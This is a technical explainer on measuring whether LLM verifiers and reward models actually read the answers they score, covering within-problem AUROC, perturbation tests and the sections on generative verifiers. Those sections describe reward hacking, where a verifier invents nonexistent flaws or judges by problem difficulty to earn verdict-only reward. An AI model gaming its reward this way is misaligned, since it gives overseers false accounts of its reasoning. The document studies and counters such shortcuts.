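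pooled AUROC = (share of same-problem pairs × AUROC on those pairs) + (share of different-problem pairs × AUROC on those pairs)

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* illustrates the difference with two problems and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy problem are correct, but just one answer to the hard problem is. Every answer to the easy problem gets a score of 1, and every answer to the hard one gets a score of 0.

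Pairing each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs. In 18 of them, both answers belong to the same problem and have the same score. Another 81 pair a correct answer to the easy problem with an incorrect answer to the hard one, and the score ranks all of them correctly. The last pairs the incorrect answer to the easy problem with the correct answer to the hard one, and the score ranks them incorrectly.

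| Pairs | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | 18 | 0.50 |
| Different problems | 82 | 0.99 |
| All (pooled) | 100 | 0.90 |

As a test set grows, same-problem pairs make up a smaller share of the total. If half the problems have a solve rate of 0.9 and half have a solve rate of 0.1, the share is 0.36 divided by the number of problems, or 0.18 percent for 200 problems. The pooled figure would barely change whether the verifier ranked all of these pairs correctly or all of them wrongly.

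Real test sets are similar. The study sampled 512 answers to each problem in two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science problems. On average, 99 percent of the pairs combined answers to different problems. The logit gap's AUROC was 0.801 on these pairs and 0.583 on same-problem pairs, so its pooled AUROC was 0.799. For the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, the pooled AUROC was 0.763, although the score did no better than chance on same-problem pairs.

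The two kinds of information also appeared in different parts of the answers. When the score used only the first 1,000 tokens of each answer, it ranked problems by solve rate nearly as well as the full score, but its within-problem AUROC was close to 0.5. Using only the last 1,000 tokens raised the within-problem AUROC to 0.626. The study uses this difference to reduce the compute needed for sampling.

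A trained verifier may not have this weakness, but the result shows that a score can reach a pooled AUROC near 0.8 with almost no ability to choose between answers to the same problem.

### When the answer-level signal survives

Kirin's probe, by contrast, gave the correct answer the higher score in 74 percent of 73 pairs of answers to the same problem, with an interval from 64 to 83 percent. The baseline did so in 52 percent. This test found a signal in the probe's scores that the earlier comparison with the baseline had left unresolved.

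The probe may not have been measuring the quality of the reasoning, though. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer usually stated its conclusion earlier than the correct one. The probe picked the correct answer in 76 percent of the pairs where it did, but in only 52 percent of the others. The probe seems to have detected from the first 48 tokens alone that the model would state its conclusion early. A simple classifier that used the words in those tokens did about as well.

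The result also didn't clearly carry over to other settings. On grade-school math problems from GSM8K, the probe picked the correct answer in 53 percent of 253 pairs (interval 45 to 61 percent), and on a related model in 57 percent of 102 pairs (interval 46 to 67 percent). Both intervals include 50 percent, but they are too wide to rule out a modest signal.

Trained detectors provide stronger evidence that scores can depend on the answer. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) compared their own detector, LOTUS, with two earlier ones, HARP and ACT-ViT. All three predict from a generator's activations whether its answer is wrong. The researchers sampled ten short answers per problem and trained the detectors pointwise, meaning on individually labelled answers.

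They reported within-problem results for two datasets. TruthfulQA contains problems that people often answer with misconceptions, and TyDiQA-GP includes a passage containing the answer with each problem. Each cell in the table gives the pooled AUROC followed by the within-problem AUROC.

| Generator and dataset | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.775 / 0.678 | 0.854 / 0.785 | 0.878 / 0.821 |
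| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 / 0.827 | 0.828 / 0.819 | 0.879 / 0.881 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.796 / 0.678 | 0.891 / 0.835 | 0.892 / 0.827 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 / 0.759 | 0.794 / 0.805 | 0.825 / 0.813 |

All three detectors separated answers to the same problem well above chance. On TruthfulQA, HARP scored about 0.10 to 0.12 lower within problems than on the pooled answers. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that more of its pooled performance came from differences between problems. On TyDiQA-GP, the within-problem and pooled scores were close for every detector, and the within-problem score was higher in four of the six cases.

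This can happen when the problem-level part of a score predicts the solve rate poorly. For example, if a detector gives high scores to all answers about history for no good reason, the error distorts comparisons between answers to history and geography problems but not comparisons between two answers to the same history problem.

These results show that pointwise training doesn't have to produce a scorer that ignores the answer. But the detectors had an easier task than a verifier that checks long solutions. The answers were at most 64 tokens long, and the labels came from automatic measures of each answer's similarity to the reference. A detector could have partly learned which phrasings tend to match the reference, and phrasing varies between answers but is weak evidence of whether they are true.

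### Problems that are not mixed

Within-problem AUROC is undefined when a problem's sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, because there is no pair of correct and incorrect answers to compare. Assigning these problems a value of 0.5 would pull the average towards chance regardless of how well the verifier performs. It is better to exclude them and report how many problems remain.

This measurement leaves out problems whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, and there can be many of them. Even with 512 answers per problem, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* had both correct and incorrect answers for only 865 of its 1,290 combinations of a generator and a problem. Kirin's 73 pairs came from 43 problems.

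Leaving problems out also makes within-problem AUROC harder to compare with pooled AUROC, which still includes them. In the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, the pooled figures covered many problems that the generator never solved, which the within-problem figures could not include. The difference between the two figures therefore reflects which problems were covered as well as which pairs of answers were compared.

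*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* addressed this by repeating its comparison on only mixed problems, which a generator solved in some attempts but not all. It measured how often the problem with the higher solve rate also had the higher average score. For the logit gap, this rate fell from 0.740 on all problems to 0.666 on mixed ones, while the within-problem AUROC was 0.615 in both cases. The difference between the two measures shrank from 0.125 to 0.051 (interval −0.007 to 0.112), so much of the original difference came from problems that a generator always or never solved.

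Sampling more answers per problem leaves out fewer problems. A problem with a solve rate of 0.99 has only a 15 percent chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers when 16 are sampled, but more than a 99 percent chance when 512 are. If a test set has only one answer per problem, calculating within-problem AUROC requires sampling more.

The unmixed problems are still useful for other tests. A verifier should reject every answer to a problem the generator never solves, so a developer should measure how often it accepts such answers. This tests the verifier's verdicts but not whether it uses the answer, because a verifier that judged by difficulty could do very well.

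### Splitting the data by problem

All answers to a problem should go into either the training set or the test set, never both. If a developer shuffles the answers and splits them at random, nearly every problem ends up in both sets. With ten answers per problem and three quarters of the answers used for training, the chance of this is:

1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

If the test includes answers to training problems, a verifier can do well by remembering which of those problems had mostly correct answers, even though this doesn't help with new problems.

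Sharma and colleagues measured the effect by training the same detectors with both kinds of split. HARP's released code splits by answer. On Natural Questions, with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, HARP's pooled AUROC was 0.810 when they split by answer and 0.677 when they split by problem. LOTUS's AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.793. The differences were smaller on TriviaQA, where HARP fell from 0.925 to 0.888 and LOTUS from 0.941 to 0.917. Both splits produce training and test sets of nearly the same size, so a reader couldn't tell from the sizes which one was used.

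Within-problem AUROC does not reveal this mistake. A verifier that memorises the correct final answer to each training problem, as Cobbe and colleagues suspected theirs did, can perfectly separate new answers to those problems. Splitting the data by answer would then produce a high within-problem AUROC that would not hold on new problems.

Related problems can cause the same trouble. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model built several training records from each source item and then split the records at random, which inflated its results. Duplicates and paraphrases of a problem should therefore also stay on the same side of the split.

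### Resampling by problem

Confidence intervals must also take into account that answers to the same problem are not independent. The usual method is the bootstrap. A developer randomly draws as many problems as the test set contains, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers to each one. The developer then recalculates the measure, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval.

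Drawing individual answers instead would usually make the interval too narrow. In the example with ten answers per problem, the design effect for the average label is 6.76, so the interval would be too narrow by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of 6.76. Pairs aren't independent either. If a problem has nine correct answers and one incorrect one, the incorrect answer appears in all nine pairs, so an unusual score for that answer affects every comparison.

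The number of problems can therefore matter much more than the number of answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* uses 30 problems from each mathematics competition and 198 from the science set, with 512 answers to each problem from each generator. The interval for the difference between the logit gap's performance across problems and within them was about two and a half times as wide on the 2025 competition as on the science set. Sampling another 512 answers to each of the same 30 problems would do little to narrow the competition's interval.

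A developer comparing a verifier with its problem-only baseline should test both models on the same sample of problems and calculate a confidence interval for the difference in their performance. Some problems are hard for both models, so using the same problems cancels much of the variation they share.

The bootstrap doesn't capture variation from training, which can be just as important. When Sharma and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random splits, HARP's within-problem AUROC on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of 0.08. Kirin found that the gain over the baseline with difficulty depended on an arbitrary detail of how the software grouped the training problems for choosing settings. Over 31 versions of that grouping, the gain ranged only from 0.052 to 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in 16 and included it in 15. A developer who trained the verifier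 and its baseline only once could easily have reported either result.

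## Changing the input to see whether the verdict follows the answer

Within-problem AUROC compares answers as the generator wrote them, so it can't show which differences between two answers affect the verifier's scores. A developer can test this by changing only one part of the verifier's input and scoring it again. These tests don't require retraining. If the verifier writes out its reasoning, its verdict may vary between runs, so the developer should also score the unchanged input several times to measure that variation.

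In the GSM8K problem about clips, for example, someone sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, so the correct answer is 48 + 24 = 72.

### Blanking the answer

The developer replaces each candidate answer with an empty string and runs the trained verifier on what remains. The score should change unless the verifier relies only on the problem. Blanking tests the trained verifier itself, whereas a problem-only baseline is a separate model.

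A verifier's output on a blanked input is hard to predict, though, because no training record had an empty answer. Even a verifier that judges purely by difficulty might give a strange score, because it learned to make its predictions at the answer's tokens, which are now missing. A sound verifier has no obvious right response either. It could output 0, since an empty answer isn't correct, or the solve rate, since it has no other information.

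A large change in the verdict is therefore weak evidence that the verifier reads answers. A negligible change across many problems, for both correct and incorrect answers, is much better evidence that it doesn't.

Suppose blanking the answers lowers every score by 0.3. The drop may only be a reaction to the odd input. But if the new scores rank the problems in nearly the same order as the original scores, the problem alone probably accounts for most of that order. The developer can also try several fillers, such as "I don't know" or neutral text of the usual length, to check that the result doesn't depend on the choice of filler.

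A verifier that makes a prediction at every token avoids the difficulty, because its first prediction depends almost entirely on the problem and it was trained to make predictions at that point. If the final prediction usually stays close to the first, whether or not the answer is correct, the verifier's verdict depends little on the answer.

### Swapping in another answer to the same problem

For this test, the developer scores a correct answer to a mixed problem, then replaces it with an incorrect one and scores the new answer. The score should fall. Because the problem stays the same, its difficulty, topic and source can't explain a change in the score. Trying every such pair amounts to measuring within-problem AUROC.

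The swap also shows how far the score falls. A verifier that scores the correct answer 0.93 and the incorrect one 0.87 ranks them properly but accepts both, and the swap only halves its odds for "correct".

Even an ideal verifier may keep its verdict when a correct answer is swapped for an incorrect one. Suppose the evidence it finds is four to one for the correct answer and four to one against the incorrect one. If the solve rate is 0.9, the answers have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.69 of being correct, so the verifier accepts both. If the solve rate is 0.5, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the verdict flips. The odds fall by a factor of 16 in both cases, so the change in odds is a better measure than the number of flipped verdicts. As a control, the developer can swap one correct answer for another, which should change the odds much less.

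As with within-problem AUROC, a verifier can do well on this test by using an answer's length or style instead of its reasoning. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that language models' false answers tend to be longer than their true ones, and that simple length statistics often detected false answers as well as more elaborate methods. A verifier that had learned to mark down long answers would pass most swaps on such data. Choosing pairs of similar length rules out that explanation but leaves others, such as style.

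### Swapping in an answer to a different problem

Cross-problem swaps are easier to set up because they don't require mixed problems. The developer pairs the clips problem with, say, the correct answer to a problem about the area of a triangle. A sound verifier should reject that answer. A verifier that judges only the problem gives it the usual score for the clips problem, while one that judges only the answer gives it the same score it had with its original problem.

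A verifier can pass this test without checking any reasoning, by detecting that the problem mentions clips and the answer mentions triangles. The same verifier might accept every wrong answer that mentions 48 friends. In normal use, all the candidates address the right problem, so detecting a change of topic doesn't help. Swapping in a different answer to the same problem is more informative because both answers share the topic and usually most of the numbers.

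Mismatched inputs are also missing from the usual training data, and they can make a scorer flag more text, whether or not the text is wrong. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, saw this in a prompted judge that looked for errors in answers based on retrieved passages. When they gave it passages from a different item, the share of errors it found rose from 0.607 to 0.761, although those passages contained no information about the errors. The judge found more errors because it flagged more text overall, and its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

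A developer learns more when a model fails a cross-problem swap than when it passes. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) paired solutions with unrelated problems. The scores from one trained process reward model (a model that scores each step of a solution) fell sharply, while another's barely changed.

The test is harder to pass by matching topics alone if the second problem closely resembles the first. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built such problems by changing one condition so that the obvious method for the original gives a wrong answer. They call this wrong answer the trap. In one example, the original problem compares a distance with how far Brian travels in seven days, and the altered version compares it with how far he travels in one day. The old method still gives 35, but the correct answer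 is now 245.

They had small models attempt both versions of each problem, rather than moving answers from one version to the other. When a model's four attempts disagreed, they asked prompted checkers to judge them. The stronger checker, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, accepted none of the 45 trap answers to altered GSM8K problems and 86.7 percent of all correct answers in the GSM8K set. On JEEBench, which has harder exam problems, it accepted only 3.5 percent of the traps, but this partly reflects its tendency to reject most answers, since it accepted only 25 percent of the correct ones.

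The small models did much worse when they checked their own answers. On GSM8K, they accepted 36.5 percent of all wrong answers, compared with 1.8 percent for gpt-oss-120b. But gpt-oss-120b had some advantages. It had helped to vet the altered problems, so it had already solved every one correctly. Unlike a pointwise verifier, it also saw the competing answers together and was told that at most one could be right.

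Keeping the answer fixed while changing the problem can also measure how much the problem contributes to a score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) gave a preference-trained reward model identical responses to two versions of a problem that differed only in a demographic attribute. The reward model scored responses higher under the versions with white and male attributes. Like any part of a score that depends only on the problem, that constant preference can't affect best-of-n selection, which compares answers to the same problem.

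### Changing one number or one step

Minimal edits address the main weakness of same-problem swaps. The developer takes a correct answer and changes as little as possible to make it wrong, so its length, layout and tone stay the same. If the score falls, these features can't be the reason.

The choice of edit matters because a verifier can catch some errors without looking at the problem. In the clips answer, the developer could change the last line to "48 + 24 = 76", which a verifier can catch by checking the sum. The developer could instead replace 48 with 42 and carry the change through, so that half of 42 is 21 and the total is 63. Every calculation is then right, and only a comparison with the problem shows that the answer is wrong.

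For a verifier trained on final answers, the edit should change the final answer. If the edit only adds a mistake to the working and leaves 72 on the last line, the training procedure would still have labelled the solution correct. A high score would then reflect the verifier's training labels rather than a failure to read the solution.

A score can also fall because the edited text is unusual, so the developer needs to make harmless edits for comparison. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a small example in which a trained reward model scores answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The plain answer "Rome" scored highest. Changing it to "Rome, GA", the city in Georgia, lowered the score, as did adding the false claim that Rome is known as The City of Love. But adding the true claim that Rome is known as The Eternal City also lowered the score at first, and the score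 recovered only partly. Some of the drop after a false addition may therefore be a penalty for saying more than necessary.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) makes another kind of harmless edit, adding valid but unnecessary steps to solved equations, such as adding the same term to both sides or multiplying through by a constant. A verifier that marks these solutions down is penalising unfamiliar working rather than mistakes. *DynaCF* (2026) similarly measures how much a reward model relies on style. It rewrites the better of two answers to neutralise formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping the content, then counts how often the reward model switches to the worse answer.

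*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) tested a trained verifier with both sorts of edit. It reports that the verifier's confidence rose for versions of a solution that stayed correct and fell for versions with broken logic. This is the desired result, but the edits shown are all to one short solution about bolts of fabric, so they give little evidence of how often the verifier would respond this way.

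Minimal edits may also be easier to detect than the mistakes generators make. In *C2-Faith* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini, prompted to act as a judge, caught 93 to 95 percent of edits that changed a single quantity or sign. It had the most trouble with moderate rewrites, which changed more of a step but kept it plausible. A verifier could pass a test of single-number edits and still miss many natural errors.

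If adding an error to an answer doesn't change the score, the verifier may have read the answer and missed the error. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) changed one line in each of a set of mathematical proofs, for example by replacing "closed interval" with "open interval", and asked models to find the error. Their accuracy dropped sharply as the proofs got longer. A developer should therefore begin with short answers and obvious errors. If the score doesn't change even then, the verifier is more likely to be ignoring the answer.

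### Removing the problem

To test for the opposite failure, where the verifier ignores the problem, the developer deletes the problem and leaves the answer in place. A verifier with this failure should give the same scores as before. A verifier that relies only on the problem has nothing left to use, so all its scores should move to roughly the same value.

It is harder to predict how a sound verifier's score will change when the problem is removed. The verifier can no longer check the answer against the problem, but worked solutions often restate the problem. An answer that begins "She sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May" contains nearly everything a verifier needs. A small change in the score may therefore mean that the verifier ignores the problem or that it has inferred the problem from the answer.

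Xu and colleagues ran this test on reward models trained to judge mathematical solutions, which are closely related to trained verifiers. They sampled 32 answers per problem and measured how much each score changed when they altered the input. Removing the problem generally changed the scores least. Removing half of the steps usually changed them more, especially when it was the last half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

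Xu and colleagues also changed the problem instead of removing it. When they replaced its numbers with random ones and left the answer unchanged, the scores moved more than when they removed the problem, particularly on GSM8K. Pairing answers with the wrong problems also moved the scores more than removal did. They conclude that these models judge whether the input is consistent and make little use of the question itself.

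They then used the altered inputs for best-of-n selection. The table gives accuracy averaged over four mathematics datasets. In the first row, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model generated 16 answers per problem. In the other two rows, a 1-billion-parameter general model generated 8.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | Problem removed | Last half of steps removed | Wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
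| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 64.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

These results suggest that not all reward models ignore the answers they score. Selecting answers with the outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 points, which a scorer that ignored the answers would not have done. The gain was still 7.4 points when the model was not shown the problem, so most of the information it needed to rank the answers was in the answers themselves.

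However, the results don't show that these models ignore the problem. Removing it reduced the outcome model's gain by 3 points, slightly more than removing the last half of the steps did. Giving it the wrong problem was far worse and eliminated the whole gain, whereas a model that ignored the problem would have chosen the same answers. More plausibly, these models compare the problem with the answer when both are present, and can often manage without the problem because the answer repeats it.

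The test also doesn't rule out judging by difficulty, because a scorer can still estimate the solve rate from an answer that restates the problem. The evidence that these models distinguish good answers from bad ones comes from the selection results, which difficulty can't explain.

### When a judge does better without the problem

A prompted judge got better when Kumar and colleagues removed the problem from its input, though they had expected it to get worse. They used 500 pairs of correct and false answers from HaluEval, a benchmark of false statements by language models, and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the false ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false answers the judge flags and the share of correct answers it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

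| What the judge received | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers flagged as false |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer | 0.645 | 54% |
| Answer only | 0.790 | 20% |
| Problem, answer and supporting facts | 0.852 | 15% |

The figures imply that the judge caught slightly fewer of the false answers when the problem was removed, about 78 percent, down from about 83. The improvement came from flagging far fewer correct answers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that seeing the problem led the judge to form its own belief about the right answer and flag answers that disagreed with it. They add that the instructions for the two conditions were also worded differently, so they can't isolate the cause.

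The 0.790 is also surprising because the judge reached it without seeing the problem. Style may explain part of this. *The Illusion of Progress* found that false answers tend to be longer in HaluEval too, so the judge could have separated many of the pairs by length or by how elaborate they sounded. The result would then resemble the hypothesis-only results in natural language inference. It shows that seeing the problem can push a prompted judge towards wrong verdicts, but it isn't a reason to hide the problem from a verifier.

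### Keeping the text fixed and swapping a label

The opposite of a minimal edit is to keep the content of the answers the same and change something that shouldn't matter. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) did this with six prompted judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old models. Each judge chose the better of two responses to an explanatory question or a creative-writing task. A short invented label followed the responses, such as one dating the first to 2025 and the second to 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

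The paper defines the *verdict shift rate* as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but its tables report how much more often the judge chose the first response under one arrangement of labels than under the other. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in this difference. Suppose that in 30 of 100 pairs the judge chooses the first response only when it has the newer date, and in 10 others only when it has the older date. Then 40 percent of verdicts changed, but the difference is 20 percentage points. The reported figures are therefore lower limits on the verdict shift rate.

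Some differences were still large. On creative writing, swapping the dates produced a difference of 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated produced a difference of 74 points for Qwen3-235B. Labels giving the author's gender produced differences between −6 and +4 points, which could mean that few verdicts changed or that changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The judges seldom mentioned the labels in their written reasons.

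Such a label differs between the two candidates, so it isn't an answer-independent cue, and these results don't show that the judges based their verdicts on the problem. A low shift rate doesn't show that a judge reads the answers either, because a judge that always chose the first response would have a rate of zero. The test is most useful alongside a same-problem swap, in which the content changes and the verdict should follow it.

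### Four imaginary verifiers

Four hypothetical verifiers each give the correct answer to the clips problem a score of 0.9. The problem-only verifier checks whether the problem is easy. The style-only verifier checks whether the answer is short. The problem-blind verifier checks whether the working is consistent, without using the problem, and the sound verifier checks the working against the problem. Each gives 0.9 when its check succeeds, 0.1 when it fails and 0.5 when the part of the input it needs is missing.

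| Change to the input | Problem-only | Style-only | Problem-blind | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answer blanked | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Longer answer to the same problem, with a mistake in the working | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Short, correct answer to a different problem | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Last line changed to 48 + 24 = 76 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
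| 48 changed to 42 and carried through | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Problem removed | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The swap to a different problem distinguishes the sound verifier from the others here only because none of them compares the answer's topic with the problem's. If the problem-only verifier also rejected off-topic answers, it would score 0.1 in that row too, but would still accept 76 and 63 as answers to the clips problem.

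## Right verdicts with wrong reasons in verifiers that explain themselves

Some verifiers write an analysis of the candidate answer along with their verdict. If training rewards only the verdict, a verifier can base its verdict on the problem's difficulty and write an analysis to match, so reading the analysis may not show a developer whether the verifier used the answer.

### How a generative verifier earns its reward

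A *generative verifier*, such as Heimdall, gives its verdict as text. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows one checking a four-step solution to a geometry problem in which a small cube is cut from the corner of a 4-by-2-by-2 block. The verifier recalculates the block's original surface area as 2 × (8 + 8 + 4) = 40 and marks the first step correct. It then checks whether the cut changes the area, works out that it removes three faces and exposes three new ones, and accepts the other steps. A program reads the verdicts from the text. To get a score, a developer can use the probability the model assigns to the word "correct", or sample several analyses and average their verdicts.

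Reinforcement learning typically rewards each of several analyses of the same answer if its verdict matches the label, as in *AgentV-RL*, but doesn't reward the reasons separately. Training then makes the text of the better-rewarded analyses more likely and the text of the others less likely.

Suppose a verifier writes sixteen analyses of an incorrect answer. In four it finds the real mistake, in eight it rejects the answer because of a flaw that isn't there, and in four it accepts the answer. All twelve rejections earn the same reward, so training reinforces inventing a flaw as strongly as finding the real one.

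A verifier that invents flaws loses reward only when it rejects a correct answer because of them, which seldom happens on a hard problem because few of the answers are correct.

### What happens to the reasons when only the verdict counts

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained verifiers to judge mathematical proofs and found that rewarding only the verdict could make their written analyses worse. Even random verdicts earn the reward about half the time, so training sometimes reinforced malformed text that happened to end in the right verdict. Repeated phrases and abrupt, unsupported verdicts then became more common. In the runs that collapsed, the analyses often then degraded severely within five to ten training steps.

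A second language model withholds the reward when an analysis repeats itself, goes in circles or jumps to a conclusion. This model doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent objection to a nonexistent flaw would still earn the reward.

Khalifa and colleagues trained verifiers on two sets of analyses. The first had 65,000 analyses whose verdicts on individual steps all matched the reference labels. The second had 128,000 and required only the final verdict to be right. The larger set produced a substantially worse verifier, probably because many analyses in that set misjudged a step but still reached the right final verdict.

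Neither experiment shows that the verifiers were judging difficulty. Bad reasons can also become more common when difficulty can't help a verifier decide, as when it compares two responses to the same problem. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models to choose the better of two such responses, and measured how many of the human experts' reasons appeared among the model's. In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the experts preferred. However, o3 had counted the characters, while o3-mini relied on a heading that described the advertisements as within the limit and also praised the emojis.

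Rewarding only the verdict lowered the average match with the experts' reasons from 25.1 to 21.1 percent. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 percent. Multiplying the verdict's reward by a score for the reasons raised the match to 37.2 percent and almost eliminated one-sided praise. A low match can understate the quality of the reasons, since a model may give a valid one that the experts didn't list, but this is less likely to explain the increase in one-sided praise.

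### How DeepSeekMath-V2 checks the critique

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, addressed the problem of verifiers inventing flaws. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, they trained a verifier for mathematical proofs using model-written proofs of problems from a collection of 17,503. Mathematical experts scored each sampled proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound overall but had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw.

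The verifier receives the problem and the proof, lists any issues it finds, and predicts the expert's score. If s is the expert's score and s′ the prediction, its initial reward is:

reward = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

R_format is 1 if the response contains the required evaluation and score, and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted response that predicts 0.5 for a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5. The reward doesn't depend on whether the issues the verifier reports are real. As Shao and colleagues point out, the verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof while "hallucinating non-existent issues". If most proofs of a hard problem score 0, it could earn full reward on most of them by predicting 0 every time and making up the issues.

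Their remedy is *meta-verification*, in which a second model checks whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Experts first graded a set of the verifier's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and Shao and colleagues trained the second model to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade, R_meta:

reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

R_score is the term 1 − |s′ − s| from the first formula. A verifier that gives the correct score but invents a flaw now receives no reward if the meta-verifier grades its analysis 0.

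On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The starting grade was high, so most analyses were probably reasonable before the change. The same meta-verifier graded the analyses in training and in this test, so part of the improvement may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier tends to grade highly. If the analyses did improve, a developer who tracked only the accuracy of the scores would have missed it.

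Meta-verification is a weaker check when the verifier accepts a proof. If the verifier reports no issues, the meta-verifier has none to confirm, so the verifier could still accept proofs of easy problems without checking them. It would lose reward only when one of those proofs was flawed.

The meta-verifier could also learn shortcuts, because its training rewards it for matching the experts' grades and not for its reasons. For example, it might learn that the verifier's analyses of geometry proofs are usually poor. Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported issue is easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. On research-level mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. However, the two figures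 cover different items, and both pool items from different problems.

DeepSeek later used the two models to label new proofs. A proof received a low score only if enough analyses gave it that score and, for each of those analyses, most meta-verification checks confirmed the issues it reported. If no analysis found a confirmed issue, the proof received a 1. This made it harder for an unsupported guess to become a training label. In the last two rounds of training, the procedure replaced human scoring entirely.

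### Requiring the right reason as well as the right verdict

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, measured how much verifiers' results depend on being graded on the verdict alone. Experts examined 888 model-written proofs and recorded the first fatal error in each invalid proof, along with any minor errors before it. One proof tries to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area. Its fatal error is in step 9, which assumes without proof that a shortest curve exists. Step 5 has a minor error in a sign convention. A verifier that rejected the proof only because of step 5 would reach the right verdict but miss the fatal error.

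Kong and colleagues prompted eleven general-purpose models to judge the proofs. They then had gpt-oss-120b compare each analysis with the expert's notes. Its comparisons agreed with human assessments 96.7 percent of the time. The *true negative rate* is the share of invalid proofs that a model rejects, and the *true positive rate* is the share of valid proofs that it accepts. *Balanced F1* is the harmonic mean of these two rates.

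When scoring required correct reasons as well as a correct verdict, the average true negative rate fell by 12.3 points, from 57.5 to 45.2, and balanced F1 fell by 9.0 points. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected, with credit for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
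| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The scoring gives partial credit, so the 12.3-point drop doesn't mean that 12.3 percent of the invalid proofs received a wrong reason. A rejection earns 1 if it identifies all the relevant errors, 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses a minor one or adds a small false objection, and 0.5 if its reasons are poor. The drop could come entirely from slightly incomplete analyses, or from poor reasons in as many as 43 percent of the correct rejections.

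The test also provides little information about acceptances. A model that accepts a valid proof gets full credit whatever its analysis contains, so the true positive rates hardly changed.

The models don't seem to have judged these proofs by the difficulty of the problems. A judge that treated hard problems as a sign of failure would reject too many proofs, but most of the models accepted too many, even though the problems were at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 was stricter and rejected 95 valid proofs, but Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of those rejections to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a serious error. A judge this strict will sometimes reject an invalid proof over a harmless detail, reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason even though it read the proof closely.

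Kong and colleagues also trained a verifier with this partial-credit scoring as its reward. The table compares the rewards for judging a proof that experts scored 0, assuming DeepSeek's meta-verifier detects the invented flaw.

| What the verifier does | Verdict-only reward | DeepSeekMath-V2 | ADVANCEDMATHBENCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the proof and identifies its errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejects the proof because of an invented flaw | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
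| Accepts the proof | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving only partial credit for a correct verdict with wrong reasons weakens the shortcut but doesn't remove it. If nine in ten proofs of a problem are invalid and such a verdict gets half credit, a verifier that rejects every proof and invents the flaws averages 0.45, while one that accepts every proof averages 0.1.

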